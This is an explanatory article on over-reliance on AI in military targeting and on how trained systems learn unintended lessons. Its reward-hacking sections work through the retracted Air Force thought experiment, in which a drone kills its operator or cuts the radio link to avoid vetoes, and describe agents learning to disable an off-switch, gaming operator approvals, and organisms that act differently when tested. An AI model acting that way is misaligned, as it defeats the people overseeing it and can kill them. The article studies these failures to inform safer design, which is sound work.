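# Over-reliance on AI in combat decisions, and machines that learn the wrong lessons in training

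## What counts as relying too much on AI in combat?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search video for targets, rank those targets, draft plans and guide some weapons during the last part of their flight. Over-reliance means depending on this software more than its accuracy in the current conditions justifies. It can happen because the software learned something in training that its builders did not intend, or because the people who receive its output accept it without checking. People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice from the software, which can get people killed too.

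Relying heavily on a machine is not wrong in itself. When a US Navy F/A-18 leaves a carrier by catapult, the pilot keeps both hands off the control stick. Kahn (2025) explains in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that the flight computer sets the angle the aircraft needs to clear the deck, and that a pilot who corrects it by hand makes a crash more likely. Engineers programmed that computer for one narrow manoeuvre, and they can read its rules and test them against the physics of a launch.

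A learned system is harder to vouch for than one with hand-written rules, because its behaviour comes from training on data or by trial and error. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes drones from the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law that recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects with a neural network. A neural network is a program with a great many internal numbers, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples, in this case hours of combat footage. No engineer wrote down what a tank looks like, so the builders have to infer the network's rule from tests, which cover only the conditions that somebody thought to include. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, a difference engineers call distribution shift. Such a shift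 is likely in war, because combat data are scarce and the enemy has good reason to behave unexpectedly.

### Advisers and weapons

A decision-support system gives a human information, target suggestions or plans, and leaves the decision to the human. The most widely used American one is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US military to combine intelligence and suggest targets. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target with no human intervention after launch. Russia's V2U drone appears to be one. McAuliffe reports in *Lethal algorithms* that Ukrainian analysts found an AI computer in recovered V2Us, and that the variants of late 2025 had no external communications hardware, so no operator could have intervened.

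Many cases fall between the two. The Fourth Law's pilot flies the drone by hand, picks a target, waits for a red flash that confirms the lock and lets go of the stick. The software then flies the last 500 metres, but it only carries out the pilot's choice. A Russian strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 is harder to classify. TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty* calls the drone fully autonomous, citing Ukrainian investigators who said it had no radio antenna and chose its own final target. McAuliffe describes a strike in Zaporizhzhia that month with the same death toll as partial autonomy, because operators had picked the general area and software picked the point of impact. Both labels can fit one flight, and saying how much of the choice the humans left open is more informative than either. *Stop Saying “AI”*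 (2026) argues for that kind of precision and treats intelligence processing, target nomination, autonomous weapons and "last mile" guidance as separate cases with separate problems.

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, observe that the debate has concentrated on autonomous weapons and paid comparatively little attention to decision-support software. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover such software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, think the neglect rests on the mistaken presumption that advice leaves human judgement intact. They object that the software has already shaped the options by the time a human starts to choose among them. An episode in Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* gives the objection some support. An AI system, drawing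 on intercepted signals and open sources, led analysts to believe that a Chinese commercial ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The US military nearly boarded the ship and came close to a confrontation at sea, although no weapon had chosen a target.

### One strike, step by step

Suppose an enemy has hidden a group of armoured vehicles near a village. There are far more images to search than analysts can check. In 2022, an executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank. So computer vision, software that finds objects in pictures, searches the images first. In Maven, it draws a yellow box on the screen around each possible target. An analyst who works from the boxes may never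 look at a patch of ground that has none.

The next step is to identify whether the box holds a tank or a tractor, and whose it is. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that Maven's object-classification software learned from millions of labelled images, and that blue outlines on the same screen mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. Human analysts are still responsible for confirming the labels.

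An analyst then nominates the vehicles for attack. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how a system might help by presenting a ranked list, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of harm to nearby civilians for each entry. Maven can also rank the available aircraft and weapons, and its users can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text, are also used at this stage. They propose courses of action and let analysts ask questions in ordinary language.

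The nomination has to pass a check against the law of war and the commander's own rules. A military lawyer and the commander judge whether the vehicles are a lawful military objective, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive for the military gain, and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. But the estimate of civilian harm that they weigh may come from software, and it may change late. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's example, the target prepares to move, the only munition within reach has a larger blast radius, and the system recalculates while the officers wait. The check can be quick. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* recounts a January 2023 exercise in which an Army corps and US Central Command, working far apart in shared software, showed that they could complete the review of a sensitive target within two hours.

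Palantir maintains that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve the targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). This arrangement, in which a person must approve an action before anyone takes it, is usually called a human in the loop. Kahn thinks the phrase creates a false sense of security, since putting a person in front of a machine does not by itself reduce the risk. The approver sees only the result of a chain of steps. If the software mistook a tractor for a tank at the second step, the approver sees a target labeled as a tank, with a confidence level and a weapon already assigned.

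During the strike, a learned system may guide the weapon, as in the Ukrainian drones. Operators then assess the result using drone and satellite feeds. If the original vision software also labeled the wreckage, the tractor could be recorded as a destroyed tank and the strike counted as a success.

Pace matters at each of these steps. Maven's goal in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to a CSET analysis summarised in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The corps ran its targeting cell with roughly 20 people, who would have 72 seconds for each decision if they split the 1,000 evenly. That figure only gives a sense of scale, because a real cell divides the work by step and many of the decisions may be trivial. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour,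 and notes that those 20 people matched the output of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that drew on more than 2,000. The comparison covers staffing and output but includes no error rate. But the CSET analysis called the older, manual process inefficient and open to error from end to end.

### Trusting too much and too little

In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied automation bias in aviation. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and it takes two forms. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, defines an omission error as failing to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it, and a commission error as following a machine's instruction without verifying it or despite other information that contradicts it. With the hidden vehicles, an analyst who overlooks a tank because no yellow box surrounds it makes an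 omission error, and one who nominates the tractor as a target because its box is labeled "tank" makes a commission error.

In an experiment in Skitka's report, eighty students did a simulated flight-monitoring task with 100 events that called for a response. Half had an automated aid that prompted them, and the others had only their instruments. The aid gave no prompt on six events and a wrong prompt on six more. Its users knew that it could be wrong and that the instruments were always right. On the six events without a prompt, the aided students missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for the unaided students. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong prompts, though checking the instruments would have exposed each one. Yet they did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84. Neither banning the aid nor always following it would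 therefore have been the best policy.

The aid was right 94% of the time. Its users guessed about 81%, yet they still followed it when it was wrong. What people say about their trust in a machine is therefore a poor guide to how they use it, which matters for any attempt to fix the problem by warning them. These users were undergraduates doing a desktop task, but the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency, meaning reduced attention to an automated task when other tasks compete for it, affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it.

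Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject machine advice that is better than their own judgement. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, note that it can persist even when people have evidence that the algorithm is more reliable than they are. An F/A-18 pilot who grabbed the stick during the launch out of distrust of the automation would be an example.

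The aim between these errors is calibrated reliance, which means trusting a system only as far as its accuracy in the present conditions justifies. Suppose a system labels vehicles correctly 90% of the time by day and 60% in dust, while an analyst working alone gets 80% right by day and 70% in dust. With 100 vehicles in each condition, an analyst who always accepts the system's label gets 150 of the 200 right, and so does one who always ignores it. An analyst who follows the system by day and their own judgment in dust gets 160 right. Compared with that rule, automation bias produces ten more errors in dust, and aversion produces ten more by day. An analyst who knows only that the system averages 75% cannot find the better rule, because the analyst's own average is also 75%.

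Kahn and colleagues add that how closely a system should be monitored depends on the importance of the task as well as the system's accuracy. An error rate of 10% may be tolerable for sorting supply requests, but when a system is choosing what to bomb, that rate calls for a check even in good light. Under the definition, a bad strike does not prove automation bias, since a careful officer can check everything and still be wrong. And when an officer carelessly accepts advice that happens to be right, the carelessness does not show in the results.

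### Why the two problems compound

A system that has learned the wrong lesson often does very well on the tests its users have seen. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give a believable example in which developers reward a system for slightly the wrong thing, and it learns to rank low-value targets that are easy to confirm above valuable ones that are not. Its users see one nomination after another confirmed, so they reasonably trust it more, and they check less. Research on automation bias suggests that people do respond this way. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. By the time conditions change and the hidden flaw starts to matter, users have lost the habit of checking. The human reviewer was supposed to be an independent safeguard,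 but how closely the reviewer looks depends on how good the software has seemed.

It is uncertain how often such training failures happen in the field. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say that researchers have observed them in experiments with advanced models, and claim only that they could plausibly affect military systems too. Kahn calls it a myth that the main risks lie in the technology, and argues that they come from the way people use it. These positions are closer than they sound, because even well-trained operators can't know about a flaw that no test has revealed, and a sound system can still do damage if the people using it stop checking it.

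### The extent of use in late 2026

Most military decision-support systems were still in research and development in May 2026, according to Kahn and colleagues. But those in service have spread fast. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites one Pentagon official who said Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, and another who credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations by region or function, use Maven, and the Pentagon is extending it to logistics, readiness and budget data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). In October the Marine Corps opened it to every command, including reserves, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

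User counts measure access more than dependence. Unnamed sources in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) cautioned that the Pentagon had disclosed very little about progress beyond fragmented deployments. Training has had to catch up, and early in 2026 Army instructors were developing a standard eight-hour course for Maven operators, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*.

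Ukraine also runs decision-support systems, such as Delta and Kropyva, which gather battlefield sensor data and make recommendations. Homeland Security News Wire lists Russia, China and Israel among the states adopting comparable tools. The use of AI in weapons is growing fastest in Ukraine. Its defence ministry said in September 2026 that hits by AI-guided drones had risen tenfold since the start of the year and that its forces used more than 70 models of AI-based systems against enemy targets, according to *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*. McAuliffe stresses that reliable numbers do not exist, but estimates that such drones make up a small percentage of the millions that both sides have launched.

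The ministry's procurement trial tested every drone in the same scenario. Each had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Two hits in three attempts counted as a pass, and six of the seven manufacturers passed. A unit that receives one of these drones knows it can hit that kind of vehicle under those conditions, but has to find out for itself how well it works in smoke, in snow or against a vehicle under camouflage netting.

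## How can a machine learn the wrong lesson from its training?

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a drone that attacked its own operator. Robinson and Bridgewater reported the talk in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, written for the Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the event. In the story, the Air Force was training a drone in simulation to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator approving or refusing each strike. The drone earned points for each site it destroyed. The operator's refusals kept it from earning points, so it killed the operator. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the refusals.

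The Air Force never ran this simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) recounts that on 2 June the Society added a notice that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson also denied running any such simulation. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, could not find the source of the thought experiment or any evidence that the events had occurred. By then the story had spread widely. TWZ's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test* carries the correction as an update below its original headline.

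Hamilton withdrew his factual claims but maintained that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. DefenseScoop asked several specialists whether it was for *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023). Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, did not think it could have happened as described, and expected the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons to catch anything like it. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that machine-learning systems often do surprising things, but rarely because they understand their situation and turn on their controller. More often, he said, they follow their directions literally or find a loophole in the scoring. He gave the example of a program that learned to pause Tetris just before the last brick fell,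 so that it never lost.

Hamilton told the story as a warning against relying too much on AI, which he described as easy to deceive and prone to unexpected strategies. In the same talk, he gave an example of people trusting a machine too little. He said that pilots had resisted Auto-GCAS even though it saves lives. Hamilton had worked on the system, which takes control of an F-16 to keep it from hitting the ground.

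### Learning from points

The drone in the story learns by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the cycle they used to train computer opponents for simulated air combat. The learning program, usually called an agent, receives the current state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, a positive or negative number. Training repeats this cycle many times and adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each state, to increase the total reward.

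For the drone, the state might include its position, its remaining missiles and the operator's decisions so far. Its actions might be to turn, to nominate a site or to fire. The total reward from one run is the return. Because luck affects any single run, training aims at the expected return, the average over all the runs that a policy could produce:

J(π) = average of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor that, when below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The designers' purpose enters this formula only through the rewards, so training cannot recover any part of it that the rewards leave out.

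### The story in numbers

Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator vetoes three. Assume a veto locks the weapon, silence counts as permission, and later points count as much as earlier ones (γ = 1). A drone that obeys destroys seven sites and earns 70 points, while one that kills the operator before any veto arrives destroys all ten and earns 100. The table shows what happens as the designers try to fix the scoring.

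| Scoring rule | Obey | Kill the operator | Cut the radio link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for each site destroyed | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Same, minus 20 for killing the operator | 70 | 80 | 100 |
| Same, minus 50 for killing the operator | 70 | 50 | 100 |
| Minus 50 as above, plus 10 for each vetoed site left standing | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Minus 50 as above, but 10 only for each *approved* site destroyed | 70 | −50 | 0 |

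The 20-point penalty fails because killing the operator still leaves the drone with 80 points, more than the 70 it gets for obeying. Each avoided veto is worth 10 points, so with three vetoes the penalty has to exceed 30. A penalty of 50 is enough here, but it would be too small for a stricter operator who issued six vetoes, because obeying would earn 40 points and killing the operator would earn 50. No penalty for killing the operator would deter the drone from cutting the radio link instead, which earns the full 100.

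If the drone also gets points for vetoed sites, its total for obeying rises to 100, the same as for cutting the link. The reward then gives it no reason to prefer either, and accidents of training may determine which it does. A veto also earns the same 10 points as a strike without using a missile or exposing the drone to fire. If the drone chooses what to nominate, it can gain by nominating sites that the operator is likely to refuse. If the scoring software gives points for any refusal, the drone can collect them by nominating barns.

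Rewarding only approved strikes works better, because a drone that removes the operator or the link can no longer earn points. But the drone now gains from every approval. If it can influence what the operator sees, for instance by choosing which images to send, it could raise its score from 70 to 100 by turning the three refusals into approvals. A decision-support system rewarded for approvals during training would have the same incentive, and could act on it without controlling a weapon.

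### What the drone would need in order to learn this

The table shows which behaviour scores best, but training may never find it. The story also depends on details that Hamilton's account left open. The drone gains by killing the operator only if a refusal blocks the weapon and the drone can fire when it receives no answer. If the veto were only an instruction, with no lock on the weapon, the drone could score 100 by ignoring it, and killing the operator would gain nothing. If the weapon stayed locked until the operator approved a strike, the drone could not destroy any sites after killing the operator.

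The simulator would also have to include the operator and the tower as things the drone can hit, and destroying either would have to stop the vetoes. Many simulator designers would have no reason to model either one. If the vetoes come from a line of code with no location on the map, no attack can stop them, whatever the reward. A more realistic simulator can therefore allow such behaviour where a crude one would not.

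The agent then has to find the act by chance. Suppose the attack takes five particular moves in a row, and an untrained agent picks each move at random from ten. Each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting the sequence. An agent would be unlikely to find it in a few hundred practice flights, but would hit it about ten times in a million simulated attempts. Each success would earn extra reward and make the moves more likely next time. DeMay and colleagues valued their dogfight simulator partly because it ran much faster than real time and allowed many interactions. More interactions also give an agent more chances to find a loophole.

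How a machine responds to human overrides also depends on its learning method. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) analysed what common methods learn in the long run when a supervisor overrides an agent's actions. Some ignore the overrides, while others learn to avoid those that reduce reward. In one example from the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by assuming the agent will take the best next action, ignores the overrides. In another, a version of a related method, SARSA, learns from the action as modified by the supervisor and tries to disable the off-switch. Developers can therefore reduce this risk by choosing a different algorithm, without changing the reward.

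Shanahan's doubt about the story as told is reasonable, and so is Hamilton's claim that the incentive is real. Designers can check each of these conditions on paper before training anything. Michael Horowitz, who then directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, defended the thought experiment to DefenseScoop on similar grounds, as a way to work through safety problems before running even a simulation.

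### Rewards that miss the purpose

The drone's scoring is an example of a mis-stated reward. Reward hacking is exploiting such a reward by earning a high score in a way that defeats the designers' purpose. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It distinguishes the true reward, which measures what the designers want, from the proxy reward, which the agent trains on. The pair is hackable if one policy can earn more proxy reward than another but less true reward. Under the first scoring rule in the table, cutting the link earns more proxy reward than obeying, but it would score lower on any sensible measure of what the Air Force wants.

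Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and bedroom, the proxy is incomplete but safe, because the owner never prefers the set of rooms with the lower proxy score. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because it gives 1 point for cleaning the attic and none for cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2 points to the owner. Leaving something out of a reward can therefore be harmless or harmful, and it isn't obvious beforehand which.

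Their main theorem is more discouraging. If an agent could follow any policy, including those that choose partly at random, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is trivial and scores every policy the same. This is because a policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. Suppose action A is worth two Bs under the proxy and three under the true reward. Swapping one A for two and a half Bs then raises the proxy return but lowers the true one. Some such swap exists wherever the relative values differ, and policies that act partly at random can make it in any proportion.

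Skalse and colleagues caution that their definition is arguably too strict. An agent will not necessarily hack a hackable reward, and some of the swaps would never come up in training. If the designers restrict the agent to a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist. Skalse and colleagues also wrote in 2022 that careful developers had usually avoided reward hacking in practice, but companies were not yet training large language models by trial and error on the present scale. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a hand-made proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

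*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less demanding test. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy. For a drone, the base policy could be the way crews fly the mission now, so reward hacking would mean that the trained drone performs the mission worse than those crews do. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under the conditions of its theorem, that the rewards it repairs are not hackable in this sense.

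Reward hacking can also start late in training. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. An evaluator who tested the system early would see a good proxy score and good behaviour, and could reasonably approve more training. The researchers therefore recommend using a learned reward to produce a policy in a safe, controlled setting, then validating the policy itself before anyone uses it.

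### Reward shaping

Designers often teach an agent the wrong lesson while trying to help it learn. A drone that earns points only for destroying a site might fly thousands of random practice runs without earning any, leaving it nothing to learn from. Reward shaping addresses this by adding smaller, more frequent rewards for apparent progress, such as flying closer to the site. DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping often encourages behaviour the designers did not intend. They preferred to start their agents on easier tasks and work up to the full one, a method called curriculum learning.

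Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes the researchers Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. Klassen gives a simplified example in which the agent loses 1 point per step, earns 100 for reaching the goal, and gets 3 extra points for every step in the right direction. A step forward therefore earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so each forward-and-back loop gains 1 point. With no time limit, the agent can earn more by looping forever than by reaching the goal.

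Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid this. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the extra reward must be

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With no discounting, this is the gain in potential. If each forward step raises the potential by 3, each backward step must lower it by 3, so the machine gains nothing extra from a loop and still loses the 2 points.

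The condition works because the extra rewards cancel over a whole run. The agent gains the potential of each state it passes through on arrival and loses it on departure, and the discount factor keeps the two amounts equal. Only the starting state's potential remains, provided that the final state has a potential of zero or that discounting makes distant terms vanish. Every policy from the same start therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also showed that the condition is necessary, because any other kind of extra reward makes a worse policy look best in at least one environment.

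According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler shaping rewards that lack this guarantee. Even when the guarantee holds, it only preserves the original reward's ranking of policies. If a drone earns 10 points for each site and nothing protects the radio link, perfectly shaped rewards will help it find the sites faster, but cutting the link will still be the highest-scoring policy.

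### Faults in the simulator

A sensible reward can still produce nonsense if the simulator miscalculates it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of this from researchers who breed programs by copying the best scorers with random changes. This method differs from reinforcement learning, but it also pushes a score upwards without any other information about what the score is for.

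In one account close to military use, the researcher Robert Feldt tried in 1997 to evolve software that would brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. A good solution stops the aircraft without putting too much force on the airframe, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. These solutions commanded a force too large for the computer's memory to hold. The number rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no strain and gave a perfect score.

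Feldt had asked for the right thing, and rewriting the score would not have helped while the force calculation was wrong. The software succeeded so quickly and so well that the result raised suspicion. A team less sure of how hard the problem was might have taken it for a real success.

Fixing one fault may only expose the next. In another account, physicists ran a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it placed all the atoms at the same point in space. After they corrected their energy model, the search found a different violation of physical law, and they gave up. Lehman and colleagues class this as a mis-stated score because the energy model supplied the score, but the model's error was also a flaw in the simulated physics, so the two problems can overlap.

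A system can learn to exploit a test meant to catch unwanted behaviour. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he paused the system after every mutation, measured the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The copying rates rose anyway. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared. His deletions had selected the organisms that responded this way, and none of them had to understand that it was being tested.

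These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues picked 32 stories from 90 submissions because the stories were surprising. Their impression was that mis-stated scores were probably the most common source of surprise. They also note that a search that exploits a bug reveals it, so engineers can repair it before they rely on the simulator for something else.

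### A wrong goal that fits the training cases

An agent can also learn the wrong thing when its reward is correct and its simulator works. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, and during training it always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers later put the coin in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.

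Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in new conditions but behaves as though it were pursuing a different reward from the one it trained on. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same points in every training level, so the reward did not favour either. The "goal" here describes the agent's behaviour, and other descriptions might fit. The researchers considered whether the agents were heading for the wall at the end of the level, but further experiments supported "go right".

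Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with the wrong goal may be more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use its skills to reach much worse outcomes. A drone that loses its way in unfamiliar terrain may crash or return without firing. But a drone that has learned to fly to the radar beside each missile site, because every site in training had one, would cross the same terrain competently and attack a radar that the enemy had set up next to a school.

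Two conditions are necessary for a machine to learn the wrong lesson in this way, though they don't guarantee it. Training has to be varied enough for the agent to acquire skills that carry over to new situations, and some other goal has to coincide with the intended one during training but diverge from it later. Adding more variety in general does not remove the second condition. The CoinRun levels already varied a great deal, but the position of the coin did not.

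A small amount of the right kind of variety in training can help a lot. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents did much better in the new conditions. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But in a maze game, where Langosco and colleagues had trained agents with cheese always in the top right corner, the agents kept heading for the corner until the cheese's position in training varied over quite a large area. These results don't give a general rule for how much variety is enough, and designers also have to know what to vary. The researchers knew to vary the coin's position because they had deliberately created the problem.

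### Incidental cues

Software that only classifies images can make a similar mistake without pursuing any goal. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails in more demanding conditions. If most training pictures of cows include grass, a network may rely on the grass and fail to recognise a cow on a beach. In one case the paper cites, a network detected pneumonia in X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scans, and could then guess from how common pneumonia was there.

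A bigger data set does not necessarily help. Cows usually stand on grass, so a million more photographs would mostly repeat the pattern. Geirhos and colleagues point out that large real-world data sets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts. The design of the network can matter more. The same researchers trained a simple network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned to tell them apart by position instead of shape. A convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image, could not have taken that shortcut.

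Mis-stated rewards and simulator faults often show up during training, because the score is high while the behaviour is visibly wrong. Anyone who watched the bicycle could see it was going in circles. Wrong goals and incidental cues are harder to catch, since the score and the behaviour both look right until conditions change. Developers usually shuffle their data, train on most of it and test on the rest, so a coincidence in the training images is also present in the test images. The star-and-moon network did very well on new images with the shapes in their old positions, but its performance fell to random guessing when the researchers moved them. If every tank in an army's image collection is on a road, a test on held-back images from that collection cannot show whether the network recognises tanks or roads, so someone has to test it on photographs of tanks elsewhere, such as in a field.

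## What wrong lessons have military systems learned from simulators and images?

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials from September 2019 to August 2020. Eight teams competed to build software that could fly a simulated F-16 in a dogfight, a close-range battle between fighter aircraft. The winning program, from a small Maryland company called Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none, using a head-on gun attack that pilots may not normally practise. Unlike in most military cases, outsiders can trace the tactic back to the rules that rewarded it, because DARPA broadcast the final and both the organisers and the runners-up published technical accounts.

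### The simulator and its scoring rule

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the arena around JSBSim, an open-source program that calculates how an aircraft responds to its controls. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes the arena from the perspective of the Lockheed Martin team, which came second. The simulator gave each agent the position, speed and orientation of both aircraft, and the agent could adjust its throttle and control surfaces 50 times per simulated second. The figures for the opponent were exact, without the noise a real sensor would add.

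There were no simulated bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone, with an aperture of 2 degrees, that extended from its nose between 500 and 3,000 feet. With the distance d in feet, the opponent lost health each second at the rate

damage = (3000 − d) / 2500

The rate rose from 0 at 3,000 feet to 0.5 at 1,750 feet and 1 at 500 feet, then dropped to 0 at any closer distance. An aircraft lost when its health ran out or when it flew below 1,000 feet. If neither had lost after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

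Under this rule, a shot from the front counted the same as a shot from behind, and a close shot counted more than a distant one. The rule had no penalty for nearly colliding with the other aircraft. Lockheed's team added such a penalty to the training rewards for one of its policies, but it applied only when the agent was chasing an opponent from behind.

The laboratory also supplied practice opponents. The simplest flew straight and level, others followed hand-written rules, and the strongest came from self-play, in which an agent trains against earlier versions of itself. DeMay and colleagues, who ran the trials, kept a library of these versions, frozen so they no longer learned. The newest version fought them until it reached a set win rate, then joined the library, and training continued with a new copy. The system used Elo ratings to pick strong opponents more often than weak ones. This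 variety keeps an agent from learning a trick that beats only one opponent. But every version fights in the same simulator under the same scoring rule, so self-play can't expose a trick that depends on either.

In the final, Heron's agent turned towards its opponent at once, fired as the two aircraft approached each other and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, counted 213 kills and 16 losses against the other programs. The agent then fought a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, who flew with a virtual-reality headset under the call sign Banger. Banger had watched the earlier fights and tried to evade the opening attack, but never fired a shot. According to DeMay and colleagues, Banger survived the first few passes only in the fifth fight, by manoeuvring hard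 out of the plane of the fight.

### Was the head-on attack a mistake?

Pilots in training normally have to stay 500 feet apart and may not attack each other head-on. The limit prevents accidents, but the Center for Public Integrity also gives a combat reason for it. A pilot who blows up an aircraft at very short range may fly into the debris, and the engine may suck in metal. The agent trained in a simulator that ended the fight as soon as the opponent's health reached zero, so debris could never damage the agent's aircraft.

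In *Welcome to the future of air combat*, an analysis for the Royal Aeronautical Society, Hunt adds that the tactic depended on knowing exactly where the opponent was. Visibility from a real aircraft is not equally good in all directions, and a pilot who loses sight of the enemy usually loses the fight. The contest also left out missiles, radar, wingmen, fuel limits and any wider mission. Hunt thinks the agent planned only for the next five to ten seconds, which would be extremely dangerous in real combat and almost sure to lose against several aircraft with different weapons.

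Yet Hunt also defends the contest, arguing that a good test removes variables so that its results are easy to interpret. This one was meant to find out what an agent could do in the simplest possible fight. The pilot, Banger, fought under the same scoring rule, with displays the laboratory had designed to match the information the agent received, and could have attacked head-on too. On this view, the agent found the best way to win DARPA's game, while Banger kept to habits formed under other rules.

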